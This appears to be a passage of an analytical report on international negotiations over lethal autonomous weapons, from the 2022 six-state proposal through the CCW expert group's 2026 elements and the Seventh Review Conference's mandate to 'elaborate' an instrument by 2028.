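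Endorsing states held a first plenary meeting in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups, but meetings are poor evidence of changed conduct, and no outside body verifies what endorsers do. The commitments required little change from the United States, which had revised its own directive on autonomy in weapons a month before the declaration's launch. Varella and Pytlak record the campaign's objection that voluntary practices would vary between countries and be unenforceable. That objection applies to the declaration and would still apply in part to a treaty, since the draft protocol relies on national reports and consultations and has no inspectors.

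The declaration is better evidence that a non-binding text can move quickly. The United States published a revised version in November 2023, nine months after the first. But the speed of adoption seems to depend more on who must agree than on whether the text is binding. The six-state proposal was also non-binding, and the expert group never adopted it. The declaration moved faster because its supporters did not need the consent of its opponents. The same was true of the landmine treaty, which is binding. Canada called for it in October 1996, and states signed it in December 1997, though it did not enter into force until March 1999.

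Ease of updating is a more convincing advantage, because treaty amendments usually need each state's formal consent. The draft protocol partly addresses this with a technical annex that the parties could update regularly.

Iwamoto writes that treaty supporters also feared a voluntary text would reduce the pressure to go further. They had some reason to, as Article 36 (2019) had already criticised France and Germany for presenting the eleven guiding principles as a "political declaration". But Austria endorsed the American declaration and kept campaigning for a treaty, so a state can support a voluntary text without giving up on a binding one. Iwamoto thinks voluntary rules may be the compromise most likely to win consensus, because some states oppose any additional law.

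### Consensus and the military powers

The sponsors made a similar argument for their own text. In April 2022 the United States, Japan and South Korea said the text had the best chance of consensus. In early June, according to Stop Killer Robots, the six sponsors suggested that no other proposal could achieve consensus. Nine states, including Austria, Mexico and New Zealand, doubted that the text would be enough. On 26 July Japan described it as a summary of what the international community could agree on at that point. Cuba answered that two-thirds of the delegations in the room wanted a treaty.

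Cuba's reply does not refute the claim, because even a two-thirds majority is not consensus. But the sponsors never showed that their own text could pass, even as a voluntary document. The Philippines had already said that the text lacked consensus, and Russia opposed new measures. On 29 July the group adopted a report without the draft's detailed measures, as Acheson (2022) describes in *Road to nowhere*.

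Human Rights Watch (2022) considered a treaty unlikely in the CCW because its members lack a common purpose, decide by consensus, set no deadlines and face threats to inclusive participation. The best counterexample is the CCW's own 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which the United States, Russia and China all later joined. In July 2022, China suggested the protocol as a model for banning what it called "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

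The laser protocol covers a much narrower subject, however. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armed forces could keep lasers for range-finding and other purposes. Many kinds of weapon can have autonomous functions, and some armed forces already rely on them for air defence. China's own category was also narrow, because a weapon had to be at once lethal, free of human intervention, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve through learning. The six-hour drone would fall outside that category if an operator could switch the drone off.

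Another difficulty, according to Iwamoto, is that the CCW regulates the use of weapons in war, while many treaty supporters also want to ban developing and possessing them, which is closer to disarmament. In July Japan wanted agreement on use before any discussion of possession, development and deployment. Argentina wanted to add acquisition and transfer. A protocol limited to use would probably have a better chance of consensus, but it would let states stockpile the weapons.

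Article 8 of the Convention allows a majority of the parties to call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 parties and notes that the conference would be open to all states. A single state could therefore not block the start of negotiations, but the conference might still be unable to adopt a text by vote, and the military powers might not accept it.

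States dissatisfied with the CCW have negotiated elsewhere before. They concluded the landmine treaty in 1997 because they found the CCW's revised mine protocol too weak. They concluded the cluster munitions treaty in 2008 after CCW talks failed to produce an agreement. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Under the landmine treaty, parties have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines in 2024.

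Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which borders all five and had never accepted the ban. Their departure supports the sponsors' concern about a treaty without the main military powers, since members may leave when they feel threatened by a state outside it. It does not show that the treaty was worthless before they left, or that a voluntary text would have restrained these five states better.

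Compliance with such a treaty could be harder to verify for autonomous weapons. New Zealand pointed out in April 2022 that treaties can restrict how a weapon operates without banning it, as the landmine treaty does by allowing Claymore devices only when a person triggers them. New Zealand added that code can change how a weapon may be used, and that drones already have several operating modes, Acheson reports. A treaty could therefore allow a drone in one mode and forbid it in another, but a neighbouring state could count a rival's drones without knowing which mode their operators would select in a war.

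## Where the talks went, from July 2022 to November 2026

### The July 2022 report and the draft articles

By the end of its July 2022 session, the expert group had received ten working papers and adopted none of them. Its report, which the United Nations published at the end of August, covers the proposals in one paragraph. Delegations had suggested binding instruments under the CCW, a non-binding instrument, clarification of existing law, "an option that prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL", and no further legal measures. The group did not rank these options or indicate how much support each had. An annex lists the six-state proposal by title.

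The group's conclusions were brief and mostly restated existing law, including the rule on state responsibility that the six sponsors had also repeated. The group recommended that its work continue and that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

In 2023 the six states and a seventh sponsor, Poland, submitted *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The subtitle, which refers to prohibitions and other regulatory measures based on IHL, closely follows the fourth option in the 2022 report and adopts the vocabulary of the two-tier approach, which treaty supporters also used. Arranging the text as articles made it easier to turn into a treaty but did not make it binding. The content changed less than the format. The sponsors still derived their prohibitions from existing IHL, so the articles offered little to a state that wanted to ban weapons IHL allows.

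The group accepted some of the proposal's content by consensus in its May 2023 report. It agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The six states had listed the same limits as options in 2022.

### The rolling text and the votes in New York

In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could cite this wording, because it mentioned an instrument but left open whether that would be a treaty. The group had until the end of 2026 and met for ten days a year under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador.

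In den Bosch introduced a draft of the elements, known as the rolling text, at the second session of 2024 and kept revising it. He later described the first version as a synthesis of states' proposals. The six-state text and the 2022 draft protocol thus became material for a single document rather than rival proposals for adoption.

On 5 September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that those states were ready to begin. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces how that number grew over the following year. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the 70 or more states that had taken this position by August 2026, one more than the campaign's threshold for calling a conference under Article 8. However, a state's readiness to negotiate in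 the expert group does not mean it has agreed to bypass the group.

The UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, took up the subject in parallel.

| General Assembly resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes of the six sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | All in favour |
| 79/62, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | All in favour |
| 80/57, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States against, the other five in favour |

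In the first resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and in the second it set up informal consultations in New York. In the third, it called on the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". None of the resolutions committed a state to a treaty, so the proposal's sponsors could vote for the first two without changing their position. The 2025 vote is more informative, because the United States voted differently from all five of its partners.

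### The last week of the expert group

The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that a majority supported the draft but the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had also formally asked at least six countries, through diplomatic channels, to back its view of the text. One diplomat took this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

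Robert in den Bosch suspended the meeting that afternoon, stopped the clock and asked delegations to return at half past seven to finish the report. They adopted it by consensus. The official date of adoption is Friday 4 September, although Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, gives Saturday.

The Washington Post later found that the United States and Russia had forced several safeguards out of the text, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by artificial intelligence, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the text also lost requirements that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users take ethical considerations into account. According to the summary, the two delegations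 brought about ten lawyers each to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the pace of the edits. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen.

Delegates confirmed most of the deletions in public four days later, at a preparatory meeting for the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records that Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version. Ireland regretted losing the passages on ethics and on legal reviews of modified weapons, and Norway regretted losing a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for bringing fundamental changes at the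 last minute. The evidence for who demanded the deletions comes mainly from unnamed diplomats who spoke to two news organisations.

The United States gave a different explanation at the same meeting, saying the group had needed more time on some issues, including how existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified systems. Lack of time may explain why delegations could not agree on new wording, but it is a weaker explanation for removing language that had been in the draft for nearly two years.

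The Post also noted that several of the deleted safeguards resembled rules in the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of that directive, but the government had not published a new version by late September. American officials evidently considered such rules workable for their own forces in 2023, but they may not have wanted an international text to lock in rules they were rewriting.

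### How the 2026 elements compare with the 2022 proposal

The most obvious advance is that the elements describe the weapons they cover. The six states had avoided a definition in 2022. In paragraph 25 of the 2026 report, the group describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The United States, which had cited disagreement about the weapons as a reason not to negotiate, praised this wording as flexible and clear.

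Robert in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the paragraph before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that understanding, a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets themselves. If they set only a class of target and let the system decide which members to strike, the system falls within the paragraph. On this reading, the Harpy is a lethal autonomous weapon and the HARM probably is not. The six states' looser 2022 test gives the same result.

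The reference to loss of life was added late to the main sentence. The chair's December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), mentioned it only in a clause explaining that a weapon still counts if someone uses it merely to injure people or destroy objects. The explanation In den Bosch gave was meant to prevent the new wording from narrowing the category, and Colombia and Ireland both referred to his explanation when they welcomed the text.

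Aurel Sari sees the opposite risk. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may validate it, and any of several weapons may fire. Sari argues that equipment that is not a weapon could then become part of a weapon system, and might need a legal review, because it can feed data into an attack. The chair maintained that the change did not alter the meaning. Sari's reading seems more natural, and governments will have to settle the point if they want to know which systems to review.

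On prohibitions, the elements are weaker in one respect than the six states' proposal. Design rule (d) of 2022 called for weapons whose effects commanders can anticipate and control, and the United States regarded it as already binding. Four years later, Brazil complained that the final text did not even acknowledge the existing ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. According to in den Bosch, the elements do require that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances, but this is a weaker requirement than being able to control those effects.

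On the human role, the sponsors accepted the word "control", which treaty supporters had wanted for years, though without "meaningful". The 2022 proposal referred to human judgement, and the United States had long resisted "control" as a standard. The 2026 text requires both control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. Italy explained that people can exercise this control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon.

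So the six-hour drone from the previous section would fall within the 2026 characterisation, but nothing in these accounts of the elements would clearly prohibit it. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people was still outstanding. Whether someone would have to watch the drone depends on how much "indirect" control the law requires. The ICRC's main criticism was that the group had recalled general principles without turning them into operational guidance.

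Like the 2022 proposal, the elements also contain measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, including measures to mitigate bias. They cover modified weapons in less detail. The six states had called for new legal reviews after certain modifications, but in 2026 France listed reviews of modified systems among the subjects still missing, along with the technical details of testing.

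Like the 2022 proposal, the elements use "must" but are not binding. Türkiye counted at least six paragraphs containing "must" and insisted that the word referred only to obligations each state already had. The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

### The positions before the review conference

Four of the six sponsors spoke in the September debate on what should come next, and none of them asked for a mandate to negotiate.

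- The United States wanted a mandate of several years with more meetings, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice.
- The United Kingdom wanted a mandate that could command broad support and preserve the consensus just reached.
- Japan wanted further discussion leading to rules that could command consensus.
- South Korea stressed that all major states had to take part, and warned against splitting the work between forums.

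Australia and Canada did not speak in that debate. The other four sponsors did, and they put consensus first, as they had in 2022. Singapore gave the plainest reason for caution, saying that a binding instrument concluded too early would not be the "gold standard" if states with advanced weapons did not join.

Many others thought the time for discussion was over. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa all asked for a negotiating mandate. Norway would have combined prohibitions and regulations with practical guidelines, since it did not think the treaty had to contain everything. Switzerland was also open to a mix of legally and politically binding parts. France preferred negotiations but offered to look for a mandate everyone could accept. Panama doubted that another round of talks was worth its cost. It proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days a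 year if the group only received its old mandate again, and suggested exploring Article 8 instead.

Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. But it supported a new mandate for the group, which it described as a forum for discussions.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The dispute was over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had also blocked the agenda in March 2022, over a different complaint.

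Once delegations turned to the mandate, they had three main plans before them. The first was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. The second, which about a dozen states wanted, was to negotiate one within a year. The third, which the United States had proposed, was to work for five more years on a non-binding instrument.

The first plan had the most support, but published figures for that support vary considerably. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint of the conference. The campaign also gives a figure of 130 for countries that favour a binding instrument in any forum, which must include some outside the CCW because the CCW has only 128 parties. General Assembly votes produce still higher numbers, in the 150s and 160s, because a government can vote for consultations or further work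 without wanting a treaty, as Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did. The figure of 98 is the most relevant to the conference, though it is the campaign's own tally.

The fullest account of the drafting is by Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he writes that by Thursday evening the key parts of the majority's plan were all in square brackets, which usually mark text that delegations have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Under another disputed sentence, the new text would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary".

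On Friday afternoon a compromise appeared, called a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the CCW is itself a framework. Treaty supporters gave up more during the night, as the "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that delegations would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with both kinds of provision but without that presumption. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer specified whether the instrument would be legally binding.

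Russia still objected, reportedly to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The expert group had dropped the phrase "negotiate an instrument" in much the same way in December 2021.

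Løvold blames both the United States and Russia. His account supports the charge against Russia better, because he identifies the words Russia refused in the final hours. He says the United States chipped away at the text earlier in the week, but he does not attribute particular edits to it. He does not mention the other five sponsors, so their positions in September remain the best guide to where they stood.

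The parties eventually agreed that the group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the work will continue until 2028, and the parties left the group to recommend what legal force the instrument should have. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

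Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That is true of Russia, which wanted talks without negotiations. The United States kept its existing veto over any binding text, but it had asked for five years and an instrument defined from the start as non-binding, and got two years and an instrument whose status is open. The task has also advanced slightly since 2023, from formulating elements of an instrument to writing the instrument. The group is due to begin in March 2027 and meet again in August.
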